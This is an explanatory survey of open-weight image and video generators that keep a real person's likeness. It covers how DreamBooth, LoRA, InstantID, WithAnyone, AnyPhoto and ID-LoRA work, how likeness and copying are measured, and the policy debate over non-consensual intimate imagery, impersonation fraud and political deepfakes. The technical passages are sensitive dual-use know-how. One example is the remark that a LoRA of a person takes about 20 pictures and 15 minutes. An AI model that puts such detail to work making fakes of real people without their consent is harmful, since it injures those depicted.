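# The open release of likeness-preserving image and video generators, and the evidence of impersonation harm

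## What likeness-preserving generators are and how they are released

A likeness-preserving generator is an AI model that makes new images or video in which a particular person stays recognizable. The user supplies one or more photographs of that person (the reference images) and usually a written description of the scene. *InstantID* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) lists advertising, AI portraits, image animation and virtual clothes-fitting among the uses. Anyone can download many of these models, and some people have used them to make sexual images and other fakes of people without their consent.

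A woman who wants a portrait of herself on a snowy summit she has never climbed can upload a selfie to a likeness-preserving generator, describe the summit, the light and her clothes in a sentence, and get back a photorealistic picture of herself there. The software generates the whole picture, including her face, rather than pasting in the face from the selfie, so her head can turn and her expression can change. A group portrait needs only a little more input. The public demo of *WithAnyone*, a model from 2025, takes one to four photographs with one clear face in each, a detailed description, and boxes that mark where each person should go. The result is multi-person synthetic media, meaning a generated image or video that shows two or more identifiable people together. The procedure is the same regardless of who is in the photographs or whether they know about it.

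Most of these generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to a very large number of captioned pictures and have a neural network estimate the noise in each from the noisy picture and its caption. After each attempt, the training software adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the squared difference between the estimated and real noise. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise step by step. The network bases each estimate partly on the user's text, so the finished picture fits the text. Stable Diffusion, the best-known open image generator, does this on a compressed version of the picture, which greatly reduces the computation needed.

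A general generator of this kind, called a base model, can produce a convincing picture of a hiker but not of a particular person hiking. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *DreamBooth* that even the most detailed description of a subject may yield pictures that look different from one another. Very famous people are a partial exception, because training data taken from the web contains many captioned photographs of them. In *WithAnyone*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's image model on group pictures of three or four people. It scored abnormally high on likeness, which they attributed to the model having already learned faces from television series.

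For everyone else, the likeness has to come from reference images, which can be used in two ways. The first is fine-tuning, or training the base model further on a small set of new examples. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation, leaves the base model unchanged and stores the additions in a small separate file. The second is an identity adapter, an add-on that steers the generator with a face supplied at the time of use and needs no training on that person. Many adapters use a face embedding, a list of numbers that a face-recognition network computes from a photograph. Photographs of the same person produce similar lists.

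A model has open weights when anyone can download its parameters, run it and change it without the developer's oversight. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) explain in *Deepfakes on Demand* that users of a closed model instead send requests to a website or programming interface that the developer controls. Open weights often come with conditions. According to *Open Video Gen Closes the Gap*, Tencent's video model HunyuanVideo is open only to developers who have fewer than 100 million monthly users and live outside the EU, the UK and South Korea. Such conditions are legally binding but do not change what the model can do on someone's own computer.

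Closed models can also preserve a likeness, and some do it better than open ones. *MICo 150K* (2026) reports that the closed services GPT-Image-1, Nano-Banana and Seedream 4.0 combine content from several photographs with a new level of realism, and that open models are significantly behind them.

### A short history

People used Photoshop to fake photographs of one another long before these generators existed, though it took time. The word "deepfake" dates from 2017, when a Reddit user of that name posted pornographic videos with actresses' faces swapped in. Face swapping replaces the face in an existing video. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that "nudification" tools, which turn a clothed picture into a nude one, became notably more available from 2017 onward. It adds that the tools of those years required skill, worked slowly and often gave unconvincing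 results.

In 2022, the London start-up Stability AI first gave Stable Diffusion to just over a thousand researchers, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), which already reported worry about fake images of public figures. On 22 August the company released the model to everyone, whereas OpenAI had kept its comparable DALL-E 2 behind its own service. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, the software developer Willison (2022) wrote that the one crucial difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing." Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* announced the weights, the code, a licence and a safety classifier that was on by default and whose settings users could "readily" adjust. The model needed 6.9 gigabytes of memory on a graphics card, so it could run on a good home computer.

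Personalization arrived within weeks. Ruiz and colleagues, at Google and Boston University, showed that three to five casual photographs were enough to teach a base model a new subject. Their method worked on both Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen. Their test set consisted of 30 subjects such as backpacks, stuffed animals, dogs and cats, but the method also worked on people. Kamachee and colleagues see this as the point at which the pool of possible targets widened. Early sexual misuse of Stable Diffusion had mostly involved celebrities, but now a few pictures from a social media account or a school yearbook were enough to target someone.

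Fine-tuning still required a separate round of training for each person, a step that adapters removed. *DVI* (2025) recounts that an early adapter, IP-Adapter, transferred general style and content but was weaker on the fine detail of a face. In January 2024 Wang and colleagues presented InstantID, which used a face-recognition network and needed only one photograph. They reported that it could match or surpass LoRAs trained on several. It worked with existing versions of Stable Diffusion, and they promised to publish the code and weights. That August the German company Black Forest Labs released Flux, a newer open image model that soon became a second popular base.

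Later models handled several faces at once. In October 2025, Xu and colleagues at Fudan University and the company StepFun built WithAnyone on Flux, tested it with up to four people in a picture, and released the model, code and dataset. *AnyPhoto* (2026) introduced another multi-person model the following March and compared it with WithAnyone on the same benchmark.

Video generators followed a similar course about three years after image generators. In October 2025, Kamachee and colleagues counted ten families of general-purpose open video models in wide use, among them Alibaba's Wan and Tencent's HunyuanVideo. Open video models have since come much closer to closed ones in quality. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) reports that the field was largely closed a year earlier, and that at least one open-weights model had reached the top three for quality by November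 2026.

Reference images are now a standard input to video models. Pika, an American video company, released a model in October 2026 that accepts up to 12 references, according to gen-ai.news' *Pika-Labs releases Pika-H3-Flex open weights on Hugging Face* (2026). A month later the Chinese start-up Sand.ai launched MAGI-2, which accepts up to 20 images, videos and sound clips. 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026) reports that MAGI-2 took first place in a public ranking of image-to-video models, and that Sand.ai plans to release the weights openly as soon as it can. A reference can show a costume or a room as well as a face, so these are general tools that can also preserve a person's likeness.

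### From dataset to viewer

Several groups of people are involved in getting from the photographs that go into a generator to the picture that a viewer sees, and each group has different choices to make.

Making these generators starts with the people who build datasets. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION-5B, a collection of captioned web images assembled by the non-profit LAION. Kamachee and colleagues describe it as weakly curated, with a substantial amount of sexual content and some child sexual abuse material. Makers of identity adapters need additional images of faces. Wang and colleagues used a dataset of 50 million captioned face images and gathered another 10 million images of people from the internet. Xu and colleagues searched the web for group photographs using the names of the people in them.

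Developers train the base model and decide which pictures to leave out of the training data, what safeguards to build in, what the licence permits and whether to release the weights. The term "developer" can cover several organisations. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* names a researcher at the company Runway and another at LMU Munich as the project's leads, with support from LAION, the research group EleutherAI and Stability AI's own team. Some developers now plan for modification from the start. Lightricks' August 2026 video release included a raw version of the model intended for fine-tuning, according to DataNorth's *LTX releases LTX-2.5*.

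The weights then go to a model-sharing site. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) defines such sites by the fact that third parties can upload models to them. Services like Midjourney differ because customers can use a model but cannot easily upload or download modified versions. Hugging Face hosts models of every kind and serves researchers and industry. GitHub hosts software in general, including models. Civitai specializes in image and video generation and caters to amateurs. The sites' staff write content policies, take models down, and can put conditions on access. In May 2025, for example, Civitai banned models designed to recreate real people.

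Modifiers download a model, change it and often upload the result, which others may change again. Much of this is ordinary engineering. The Chinese company MiniMax openly released its video model H3 in August 2026, and 江 (2026), in *英伟达团队下场！国产视频模型开源，硅谷公司上门谈授权*, reports over 24 million downloads and more than 300 public derivatives in a little over three weeks. One team reduced the model's memory use so that it would run on more consumer graphics cards, a well-known programmer got it running on Apple computers, and an Nvidia team used it to sharpen low-resolution video. Pika's October model is also a modified H3. Other modifiers train LoRAs of a named actress, or LoRAs that make a video model better at pornography. Hawkins and colleagues found that making a LoRA of a particular person takes as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes. Work that makes a base model faster or lighter helps all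 its users, whatever their purpose.

App makers wrap modified models in a simple interface. Some of these apps make business portraits. Others are "nudify" apps, which let people with no technical skill make a fake nude in minutes. Kamachee and colleagues report that there are dozens of them. People with technical skill can instead download a model and work in private, where no company sees the request or the result.

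The images then spread through social networks, message boards, chat groups and pornography sites, whose moderators see the finished picture but may not know which model produced it. Civitai hosts both models and the pictures and videos people make with them. A closed service involves fewer parties, because one company trains the model, runs it and offers the app. That company could refuse a request at any of those points, but it may not. In late December 2025, users of xAI's Grok used its image-editing feature to make sexual pictures of real people on a large scale.

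### Three harms under one word

"Deepfake" has no settled meaning. Hawkins and colleagues use it in one place for depictions of identifiable people made without consent, and in another for synthetic content of identifiable people that appears entirely authentic. A convincing synthetic portrait made with its subject's consent is a deepfake only under the second definition. The word also covers at least three kinds of harm that work differently.

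Non-consensual intimate imagery is sexual or nude imagery of a real person, made or shared without that person's agreement. A woman whose colleagues pass round a fake nude of her suffers even if they all know it is fake, so a label on the picture gives her little help. Hawkins and colleagues cite an estimate that 99% of sexual deepfakes target women and girls. The term excludes pornography of invented adults, but many counts of sexual models and pictures do not separate real people from invented ones. Sexual images of children are a separate legal category, in which consent is irrelevant.

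Financial fraud by impersonation works only if the victim believes it. A fraudster impersonates a company director on a video call, or a television presenter recommending an investment, and the victim pays. This harms both the person who loses the money and the person whose face the fraudster used. The fake image or video is only part of the scheme, which may also need a cloned voice, a live conversation or a stolen account.

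Political or reputational impersonation falsely shows a person doing or saying something, in order to change what others think of them or of events. Public figures are the obvious targets, but private people such as schoolteachers can be targets too. As in fraud, it matters whether viewers believe the depiction, though it need not involve money. The line between this kind of impersonation and satire is hard to draw. Gorwa and Veale list non-consensual pornography and disinformation as separate things that generative models make quick and cheap to produce.

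One image or video can belong to more than one of these groups. A blackmailer who threatens to publish a fake nude is after money, and a fake sex tape of a candidate is an attack on both the candidate and the campaign. Still, evidence about one harm is poor evidence about another. For example, a finding that most fake nudes are made with open models would not show which tools fraudsters use.

### What is in dispute

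It is widely agreed that people misuse these models, but not who should be held responsible. Stability AI's 2022 licence made users responsible for ethical and legal use. When Hugging Face blocked a text model trained on hateful message-board posts that same year, one user objected that "a model is a tool." Gorwa and Veale accept that models are tools, but hold that a generative model can do more damage than any single piece of harmful content. Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers who release capable video models without filtering the training data or building in safeguards foreseeably contribute to harm they could have reduced, and that sites which do not police such models amplify that harm.

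Much of the disagreement over open release is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that one more open model may add little harm if Stable Diffusion and Wan are permanently on thousands of hard drives. A related disagreement is about displacement, the movement of users to another site or tool after one is restricted. The extent of displacement determines whether a ban like Civitai's reduces abuse or only moves it elsewhere.

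Researchers also disagree about how much of their work needs downloadable weights rather than supervised access, and about whether it is fair to use celebrities' photographs in face datasets without their consent. There is also no agreement on how well gradual release, built-in safeguards or hidden watermarks work once users can alter the software. Another dispute is whether legal liability should fall on the person who made the picture, the site that hosted the model or the company that trained it.

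## How a generator learns or copies a face

A base model can generate any number of faces, but it needs information about a particular face to reproduce it. Fine-tuning stores that information in the model's parameters, while an identity adapter takes it from a photograph each time someone makes a picture. A fine-tuned add-on shared online can be a file about one person, which the staff of a model-sharing site can find and delete. An adapter is shared as a general file that works on almost any face and contains nothing about the people its users depict.

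### Training a model on one person

DreamBooth, the method that Ruiz and colleagues introduced in 2022, ties a person or thing to a rare word. The user gives every photograph of the subject the same caption, which combines the rare word with an ordinary noun, as in "a [V] dog", where [V] is the rare word. For a person, the noun might be "woman". Training then works much as it did for the base model, by reducing the error in the network's estimates of noise. Eventually the phrase produces this particular dog, and the user can put it into new descriptions, such as one that places the dog at the Acropolis.

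Both the label and the noun in the phrase matter. Ruiz and colleagues found that ordinary words such as "special" worked poorly as labels, because training has to undo their existing meaning before it can attach a new one. The noun lets the model use what it has already learned about the whole class. The base model was trained on huge numbers of pictures of other people turning their heads and laughing, so a handful of photographs of a woman, taken from a few angles and in a few moods, only has to supply what is particular to her.

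Training on so few pictures can damage a model. Ruiz and colleagues saw theirs gradually lose the ability to generate other members of the class, a problem they call language drift. Its pictures also tended to fall back on the poses in the photographs. Their remedy uses the base model's own output. The unaltered model first generates pictures from the plain phrase "a dog", and training then minimizes this sum:

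error on the subject's photographs + λ × error on the generated pictures

The number λ sets how much the generated pictures count. The second term penalizes the model for losing what it could do before and keeps the results varied.

Textual Inversion, a rival method from the same period, leaves the network unchanged and learns only the new word. People who compared the two preferred DreamBooth's likeness in 68% of cases and Textual Inversion's in 22%, and were undecided about the rest. The test used objects and pets, so it shows the advantage of changing the network but doesn't measure how well either method captures a human face.

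The original DreamBooth changes the entire network, so each new subject requires a complete copy of the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) had already addressed this problem for language models. Neural networks consist largely of matrices, grids of numbers that multiply the data passing through. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix W. Hu and colleagues guessed that the change a new task needs is much simpler than W itself and can be expressed as the product of two thin matrices, B and A. Training therefore leaves W fixed and adjusts only B and A, and the new matrix is W + BA. B starts as all zeros, so BA has no effect until training begins.

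Flux represents each small patch of a picture as 3,072 numbers, so a matrix that turns one such list into another has 3,072 × 3,072 = 9,437,184 entries. In an add-on of rank 16, A has 16 rows and 3,072 columns, and B has 3,072 rows and 16 columns. Together they have 2 × 16 × 3,072 = 98,304 entries, about 1% as many. A reduces the 3,072 incoming numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 3,072, so the add-on can alter the matrix in only 16 independent directions. This would severely limit a network that had to learn to draw from scratch, but it matters much less when the network can already draw people and only needs to learn one more person.

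Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough even where the full rank was 12,288. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, they cut the size of each customized version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions plus the base model would take about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Switching between versions is quick because the software can subtract one BA from the matrix and add another.

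DreamBooth and LoRA are easy to combine. Someone can use DreamBooth's captions while training only B and A, which produces a small file that lets anyone with the same base model generate the person in the training pictures. But a LoRA can store any change to a model, not just one person's likeness. The multi-person model in *AnyPhoto* includes a LoRA that was trained on about 700,000 pictures and works on any face, so counting LoRAs doesn't show how many people have been copied.

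### Reading a face at the time of use

Adapters build on the part of a generator that connects the text to the picture. As a picture takes shape, the network compares each patch with each word of the description, works out how relevant each word is to that patch, and adds a weighted mix of information from the words. This operation is cross-attention. IP-Adapter, the early adapter on which InstantID builds, runs a second cross-attention in parallel for the reference image and adds the two results:

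Attention(Q, K_text, V_text) + λ × Attention(Q, K_image, V_image)

Q comes from the patch, the Ks are matched against Q, and the Vs carry the information the patch receives. The weight λ sets how strongly the reference image affects the result.

InstantID begins with a face embedding, which a face-recognition network computes from a single reference image. IP-Adapter originally used CLIP, a general network trained to match pictures with captions. According to Wang and colleagues, CLIP mostly captures broad features such as composition, style and colour, because the captions in its training data match their pictures only loosely. Face-recognition networks learn to tell people apart, so their embeddings preserve the differences between faces.

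Next, a small trained layer in the image adapter converts the embedding into the format that the generator uses for words, and the parallel cross-attention feeds it into the picture. Wang and colleagues argue that the adapter alone gives only a rough likeness, and that strengthening the image's influence weakens the text's control.

IdentityNet adds landmark guidance to the generator. It is a trainable copy of part of the generator that runs alongside the original and adds corrections to its results. It receives the face embedding in place of text, along with a map of five points: two for the eyes, one for the nose and two for the mouth. The map roughly fixes the face's position and the direction it is turned. A more detailed map would also have fixed the shape of the face and whether the mouth was closed, making both hard to edit. With no map, the face was so unconstrained that good pictures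 were hard to get.

Wang and colleagues trained only the added parts and left the base model unchanged, so InstantID also works with other people's modified versions of that base model, including versions its developers have never seen. This helps artists who want a likeness in an unusual style, but the mechanism does not restrict its use to them. InstantX's *InstantID Model Card* on Hugging Face lists a permissive Apache licence and about 40,000 downloads in a month, and states that the developers accept no responsibility for misuse.

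Some adapters use more than one photograph. *PhotoMaker* (2023) merges several into a single "stacked" embedding, and can also mix two people into a new face. Other adapters are designed to interfere less with the base model. In *PuLID*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) observed that adding a face to a picture often also changed its background, lighting and style, and that the adapters with the best likeness tended to change these the most. They thought InstantID had gained likeness but lost some flexibility.

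They traced the problem to the way developers train adapters. Usually the software crops the face out of a picture, gives it to the adapter, and has the network reconstruct the same picture. The network can do this better by using everything in the crop, including the lighting and the angle of the head. This causes problems when a user asks for something the reference image does not show.

PuLID's training adds a fast generator that produces a finished picture in four steps. The generator makes two pictures from the same description and starting noise, one using the reference face and one without it. The training penalizes differences in how the text affects the two pictures, so the adapter learns to change the person while leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. It also compares the embedding of the finished face with that of the reference. Earlier developers often made that comparison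 on half-finished pictures, where noise made face-recognition networks trained on clear photographs unreliable.

### Measuring likeness and copying

A face embedding is typically a list of 512 numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions. Deng (2018), in *ArcFace*, proposed a way of training a face-recognition network that measures the difference between two faces as the angle between their arrows. The training demands an extra margin of angle between different people, so photographs of one person end up close together and well away from everyone else's. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between arrows a and b:

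sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. Two arrows that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. The score is not the probability that two photographs show the same person.

Xu and colleagues used this measure to compare WithAnyone with other models on 435 real photographs of one to four people. For each photograph, the models received a description and a separate reference image of each person, but not the photograph itself, which was the target. The researchers then measured how similar each generated face was to the reference and to the target, averaging the results of three face-recognition networks.

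In the one-person cases, the two real photographs of each person, the reference and the target, had an average similarity of 0.521, because pose, expression, make-up and lighting all alter an embedding. InstantID's pictures scored 0.734 against the reference, so they resembled it more closely than a second real photograph of the person did. They scored 0.464 against the target. WithAnyone's pictures scored 0.578 against the reference and 0.460 against the target. The two models were almost equally good at depicting the person in the new scene, and InstantID's much higher score against the reference mostly reflects copying.

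Similarity to the target does not expose copying by itself. Someone who ignored the description and handed back the reference image unchanged would score 0.521 against the target, more than any of the 15 models in the one-person test. Xu and colleagues therefore devised a separate copy-paste measure:

copy-paste = (angle from generated face to target − angle from generated face to reference) / angle between target and reference

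An exact copy of the reference scores 1, and an exact match with the target scores −1. The scores can be approximated from the average similarities. The 0.521 between two real photographs corresponds to an angle of 58.60 degrees. InstantID's faces were 62.35 degrees from the target and 42.78 from the reference, so its score is roughly (62.35 − 42.78) / 58.60, or 0.33. WithAnyone's is roughly (62.61 − 54.69) / 58.60, or 0.14. The published figures, 0.337 and 0.144, differ slightly because they are averages of individual scores.

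Reducing this copying makes a generator more useful for both honest and dishonest purposes. Xu and colleagues found that other face-specific models often failed to make a person smile if the reference showed a neutral expression, and often could not change the direction of the head or the eyes. A model that copies less can show the same person laughing, shouting or looking at someone else, so a forger can make a wider range of fakes from a single neutral portrait. A fake that does not reproduce a known photograph may also be harder to expose by finding the original.

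By this measure, PuLID's training did little to solve the problem. The version that Xu and colleagues tested scored 0.705 against the reference and 0.315 for copying, close to InstantID. OpenAI's GPT-4o copied much less, at 0.178, but was also a little less faithful to the target, at 0.425. A picture of a stranger would also get a low copying score, so the researchers ranked models on copying only if they scored above 0.40 against the target.

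The scores also match human judgment imperfectly. Ten participants ranked pictures from five models, and their rankings correlated only moderately with the copy-paste measure (0.44) and less with the similarity scores (0.33). They did rank WithAnyone first on average for likeness, lack of copying, fit with the description and visual appeal. On another benchmark, scored by a vision-language model, GPT-4o received 8.12 and WithAnyone 6.52. Xu and colleagues object that such models are poor at telling individuals apart and respond more to pose and background.

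WithAnyone has a lower copying score mainly because its training data includes many different photographs of the same celebrities. Its training begins with reconstruction, like that of earlier adapters. But for half the examples in a later phase, the reference and the target are different photographs of the same person, so copying the reference no longer reproduces the target. When Xu and colleagues trained a version without this phase, its copy-paste score on two-person pictures was 0.239, compared with 0.161 for the full model, while similarity to the target was practically the same.

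Two further parts of the training concern identity. One is a penalty of 1 − sim(g, t), where g is the embedding of the generated face and t that of the target. Recognition software first has to find the eyes, nose and mouth, which is unreliable in a noisy, unfinished picture, so the researchers used their positions in the target instead. This is much cheaper than generating a finished picture as PuLID does. The other part is a contrastive loss, which rewards closeness to the right person and distance from everyone else:

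−log [ exp(sim(g, r) / τ) / Σ exp(sim(g, n) / τ) ]

Here r is a reference image of the right person, the sum runs over the embeddings n of other people, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates near embeddings from far ones. The full model used 4,096 other faces for each comparison. With only 63, similarity to the target fell from 0.405 to 0.368. Training only on FFHQ, a collection of about 70,000 portraits, lowered it to 0.224. The gains therefore depend heavily on a large collection of photographs of identifiable people.

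### Several people in one picture

When a scene has two or more people, a generator also has to put each face on the right body and keep the faces distinct. It may mistakenly swap two people, leave someone out, add a stranger, or mix two people's features.

An early method for two people, in *Imagine yourself* (2024), joins the embeddings of both reference images into one sequence, and the network learns from examples which reference belongs to which person in the picture. WithAnyone instead uses a box to mark each person's position. It converts each face embedding into eight word-like tokens, and a mask lets those tokens affect only the image patches inside that person's box.

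To measure blending, Xu and colleagues compared each generated face with the other people in the target image. For a picture of Anna and Beth, they would compare the generated Anna with the real Beth and the generated Beth with the real Anna, then average the two results. A lower score means less blending. WithAnyone scored 0.079 for two people and 0.045 for three or four. UniPortrait, another multi-person model, scored almost the same, at 0.075 and 0.048.

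*AnyPhoto* pastes each reference face onto a blank canvas where the person should appear, and gives the pieces of that face the same coordinates as the matching patches of the new picture. The software lets the text and the new picture use information from every face, but blocks information from passing between faces to keep them from mixing. It also uses the face embedding to adjust the calculations in every layer that processes the pasted face, giving more weight to the features that identify the person.

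This table sets the results of AnyPhoto beside those that Xu and colleagues reported for WithAnyone and UniPortrait on the same benchmark.

| People in picture | Model | Similarity to reference | Similarity to target | Copy-paste score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | UniPortrait | 0.677 | 0.447 | 0.265 |
| One | WithAnyone | 0.578 | 0.460 | 0.144 |
| One | AnyPhoto | 0.600 | 0.448 | 0.176 |
| Two | UniPortrait | 0.601 | 0.367 | 0.254 |
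| Two | WithAnyone | 0.551 | 0.405 | 0.161 |
| Two | AnyPhoto | 0.577 | 0.401 | 0.189 |
| Three or four | UniPortrait | 0.517 | 0.343 | 0.178 |
| Three or four | WithAnyone | 0.561 | 0.414 | 0.171 |
| Three or four | AnyPhoto | 0.587 | 0.424 | 0.186 |

All three models did worse with two people than with one. WithAnyone and AnyPhoto did no worse with three or four than with two, though each group contains different photographs, so small differences between groups mean little. AnyPhoto was closer to the target than WithAnyone with three or four people, but it copied more in every group. *AnyPhoto* reports better likeness together with less copying, which is only partly true in comparison with WithAnyone.

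AnyPhoto's development also shows that a high similarity score can be misleading. With the face canvas but no measures against copying, the model scored 0.821 for similarity to the reference and 0.486 for similarity to the target, both above the finished version, but its copy-paste score was 0.483. When a user asked for a line drawing, the face remained a photographic patch. Swapping in other photographs of the same person and degrading the pasted faces cut copying to 0.071, but similarity to the target fell to 0.215. Likeness recovered only when the training also rewarded similar face embeddings, which gave final scores of 0.424 for similarity and 0.186 for copying.

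Scenes with more than one person remain difficult. AnyPhoto can mix or swap people whose faces overlap, and very small faces come out blurred. If a user supplies two references and asks for three people, who gets which face is unpredictable. *Cross-Person Identity Change Under Source-Coupled Multi-Human Generation* (2026), a study of UniPortrait, found that regenerating one person in a two-person scene also changed the measured identity of the other.

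*Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) scores each generated face against several photographs of the person instead of one, which makes sense because two real photographs of the same person can differ considerably. Most of the models it tested reproduced faces less accurately as the number of people in a picture grew, even when the pictures looked plausible. Phota, a system that keeps a lasting profile of each person, preserved likenesses much better. Models are also accepting more people, and WithEveryone, which appeared in August 2026, handles up to ten.

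### Faces with voices

To make a fake video of someone talking, people have typically cloned the voice first and then animated a face to match. The voice-cloning software has no information about the scene, so a voice sampled in a quiet studio still sounds like calm studio speech even when the video shows the person shouting angrily in a storm.

*ID-LoRA* (Dahan, Yanuka and colleagues, 2026) generates the voice and the video together. The researchers trained one general add-on for LTX-2, an audio and video model, on about 3,000 pairs of clips, so despite its name, ID-LoRA needs no training on the person it depicts. A user supplies an opening frame, a short recording of the voice, and a description. The face comes from the opening frame. For the voice, the software places the recording in the same sequence as the new soundtrack, so the network can refer to it throughout. It also gives the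 recording negative time positions so that the network treats it as separate from the new speech.

A further technique strengthens the voice. At each step the network estimates the noise once with the recording and once without it, and the software exaggerates the difference:

final estimate = estimate without + s × (estimate with − estimate without)

When s is greater than 1, the result moves further towards whatever the recording contributed, such as the timbre and rhythm of the voice.

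Dahan and colleagues compared ID-LoRA with Kling 2.6 Pro, a closed commercial model. ID-LoRA was preferred by 73% of raters for voice similarity and 65% for speaking style. When the recording and the new scene came from different videos, ID-LoRA scored 0.477 for voice similarity and Kling scored 0.385. ID-LoRA also scored higher than Kling for facial likeness, 0.874 to 0.854, but three systems that cloned the voice separately scored slightly higher than both, between 0.890 and 0.894. These face scores are far higher than those for still pictures because the opening frame already shows the person as they appear in the target video.

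The comparison used test clips from only 63 speakers, but in it a modest academic project outperformed a commercial product on voice. Other groups have trained joint models on far more data. Dahan and colleagues cite MM-Sonate, which was trained on about 100 million pairs, and DreamID-Omni, which was trained on about a million examples and can also generate scenes with several people.

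## Three views on open release

Views on the open release of likeness-preserving generators fall roughly into three camps. The first favours open release and would hold users responsible for any abuse they commit. The second accepts open release if the developer first builds in safeguards and widens access in steps. The third wants developers to withhold, or governments to outlaw, models and add-ons used mainly to depict real people without their consent.

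The camps overlap. Many people who defend releasing a base model would still want a model-sharing site to delete a LoRA made to generate nudes of a named actress. Most of the dispute concerns general tools such as Wan or InstantID, which have many legitimate users but also work well for abuse.

### The case for open release

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the benefits of open release. Its 25 authors include academics and people at Hugging Face, GitHub, Meta and Mozilla. The paper covers foundation models, which are large general models that other people adapt, such as Stable Diffusion.

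Supporters of open release begin with who decides what a model may do. A company that keeps its weights private decides alone, including whether anyone can use a face generator to mock a president. When the weights are open, other developers can set different limits. Open weights also let people run models on their own computers. Kapoor and colleagues stress that this is important for health care and finance, but it matters for faces too, because someone who wants pictures of herself doesn't have to send her photographs to a company.

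Outside researchers, auditors and journalists can examine an open model more closely than one behind a website. They can also repeat an experiment years later, which is hard with closed models because companies regularly retire them. Businesses that adapt open models depend less on a few large suppliers. And if everyone builds on the same closed model, one flaw in it can affect them all.

Most of these benefits have limits. Studying how a model became biased requires its training data as well as its weights, and few open developers publish that data. Openness also does little to reduce concentration among chipmakers. Among the benefits of face and voice generators, Dahan and colleagues list dubbing that keeps the speaker's own voice, avatars for people with speech impairments, and showing actors in scenes too dangerous to film.

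Supporters of unrestricted release also argue that the user is responsible for misuse, since often only the user knows whether the person in the photograph consented. They would penalize the user and anyone who spreads the picture, and let artists and researchers keep their tools. Kamachee and colleagues reject much of the case for unrestricted release, but they accept that the capabilities behind consensual and abusive images are identical or very similar.

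The argument is weaker for tools with a narrow purpose. Someone who trains a LoRA to generate nudes of a colleague knows what it is for, and so do the people who run a site that hosts it under her name. Gorwa and Veale warn that someone could also connect a model to an automated system that keeps making such images and spreading them online.

### The marginal-risk test

Supporters of open release also question how much harm a release adds. To assess this, Kapoor and colleagues adapted threat modelling from computer security into a six-step procedure and applied it to digitally altered intimate images.

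1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. The perpetrators here are typically individuals, or groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram, who make images of people they know and of public figures.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this purpose, and a Telegram bot using older techniques had produced over 100,000 sexualized images of women by 2020.
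3. Establish the existing defences. The older software had spread widely and ran on ordinary computers, so attempts to restrict it were unlikely to be enough. Platforms could still remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals between them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to this risk. People had used them to make vast amounts of intimate imagery within two years. Someone with an open model can fine-tune it on a particular person and pass the result to others who have no expertise. Users can also easily get round an open model's guardrails, whereas the developer of a closed model can enforce them.
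5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. Many image models run on a phone or a laptop, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible. A crackdown on models tailored to making this imagery, however, is "feasible and warranted".
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already in circulation, and some will use small, anonymous or encrypted services to do it.

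Though broadly sympathetic to openness, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models pose considerable marginal risk for intimate imagery, and that plausible defences seem hard to mount. When they applied the same steps to automated searches for software flaws, they found the marginal risk low. They also checked seven published analyses of different misuses and judged six incomplete. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, an article on related work, calls the evidence for biological and cyber risks overstated but also makes an exception for intimate imagery.

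NTIA's *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, part of a report by a US government agency, applies the same test. It finds that open models increase the risk of intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material compared with both closed models and older technology. One reason is that the volume of material can overwhelm moderators and the police. The agency was less sure about political deepfakes, because people can already make them with closed models.

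Evidence of a marginal risk does not by itself justify every restriction. Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) accepts that the harm from intimate imagery is better documented than most, but objects to proposals to require a licence for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The image models behind these harms need far less computing power, so such a rule would not cover them. That gap may be shrinking. NTIA knew of no open text-to-image model with more than 10 billion parameters, but LTX-2, the model ID-LoRA runs on, has about 19 billion.

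Dahan and colleagues use this kind of comparison to defend ID-LoRA. They acknowledge that people could use it to clone someone's face and voice without permission. But they write that ID-LoRA does not introduce "fundamentally new risks" beyond those of Kling, ElevenLabs and HeyGen, commercial systems that offer similar capabilities at scale. They add that an open framework helps other researchers study and reduce the risks.

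This is reasonable as a claim about kinds of harm, because fraudsters could already try to make a talking fake of a company director with a commercial service. It is much weaker as a claim about the amount of harm, because the same paper presents ID-LoRA as the first method to personalize face and voice in a single pass, and as better than Kling at imitating voices. The comparison also leaves out defences, the third step of the marginal-risk test. A company can refuse a request, keep a record of it or close the customer's account, but it has no such control over a model on someone else's computer. Dahan and colleagues recommend watermarks, provenance metadata and explicit consent from the people depicted, but a private user can ignore the consent requirement.

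Still, a closed service is safer only if the company enforces its rules, and the mass misuse of Grok in late 2025 shows that it may not. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed releases are intrinsically safer. Nobody can show whether ID-LoRA adds risk without knowing how often commercial services stop impersonators.

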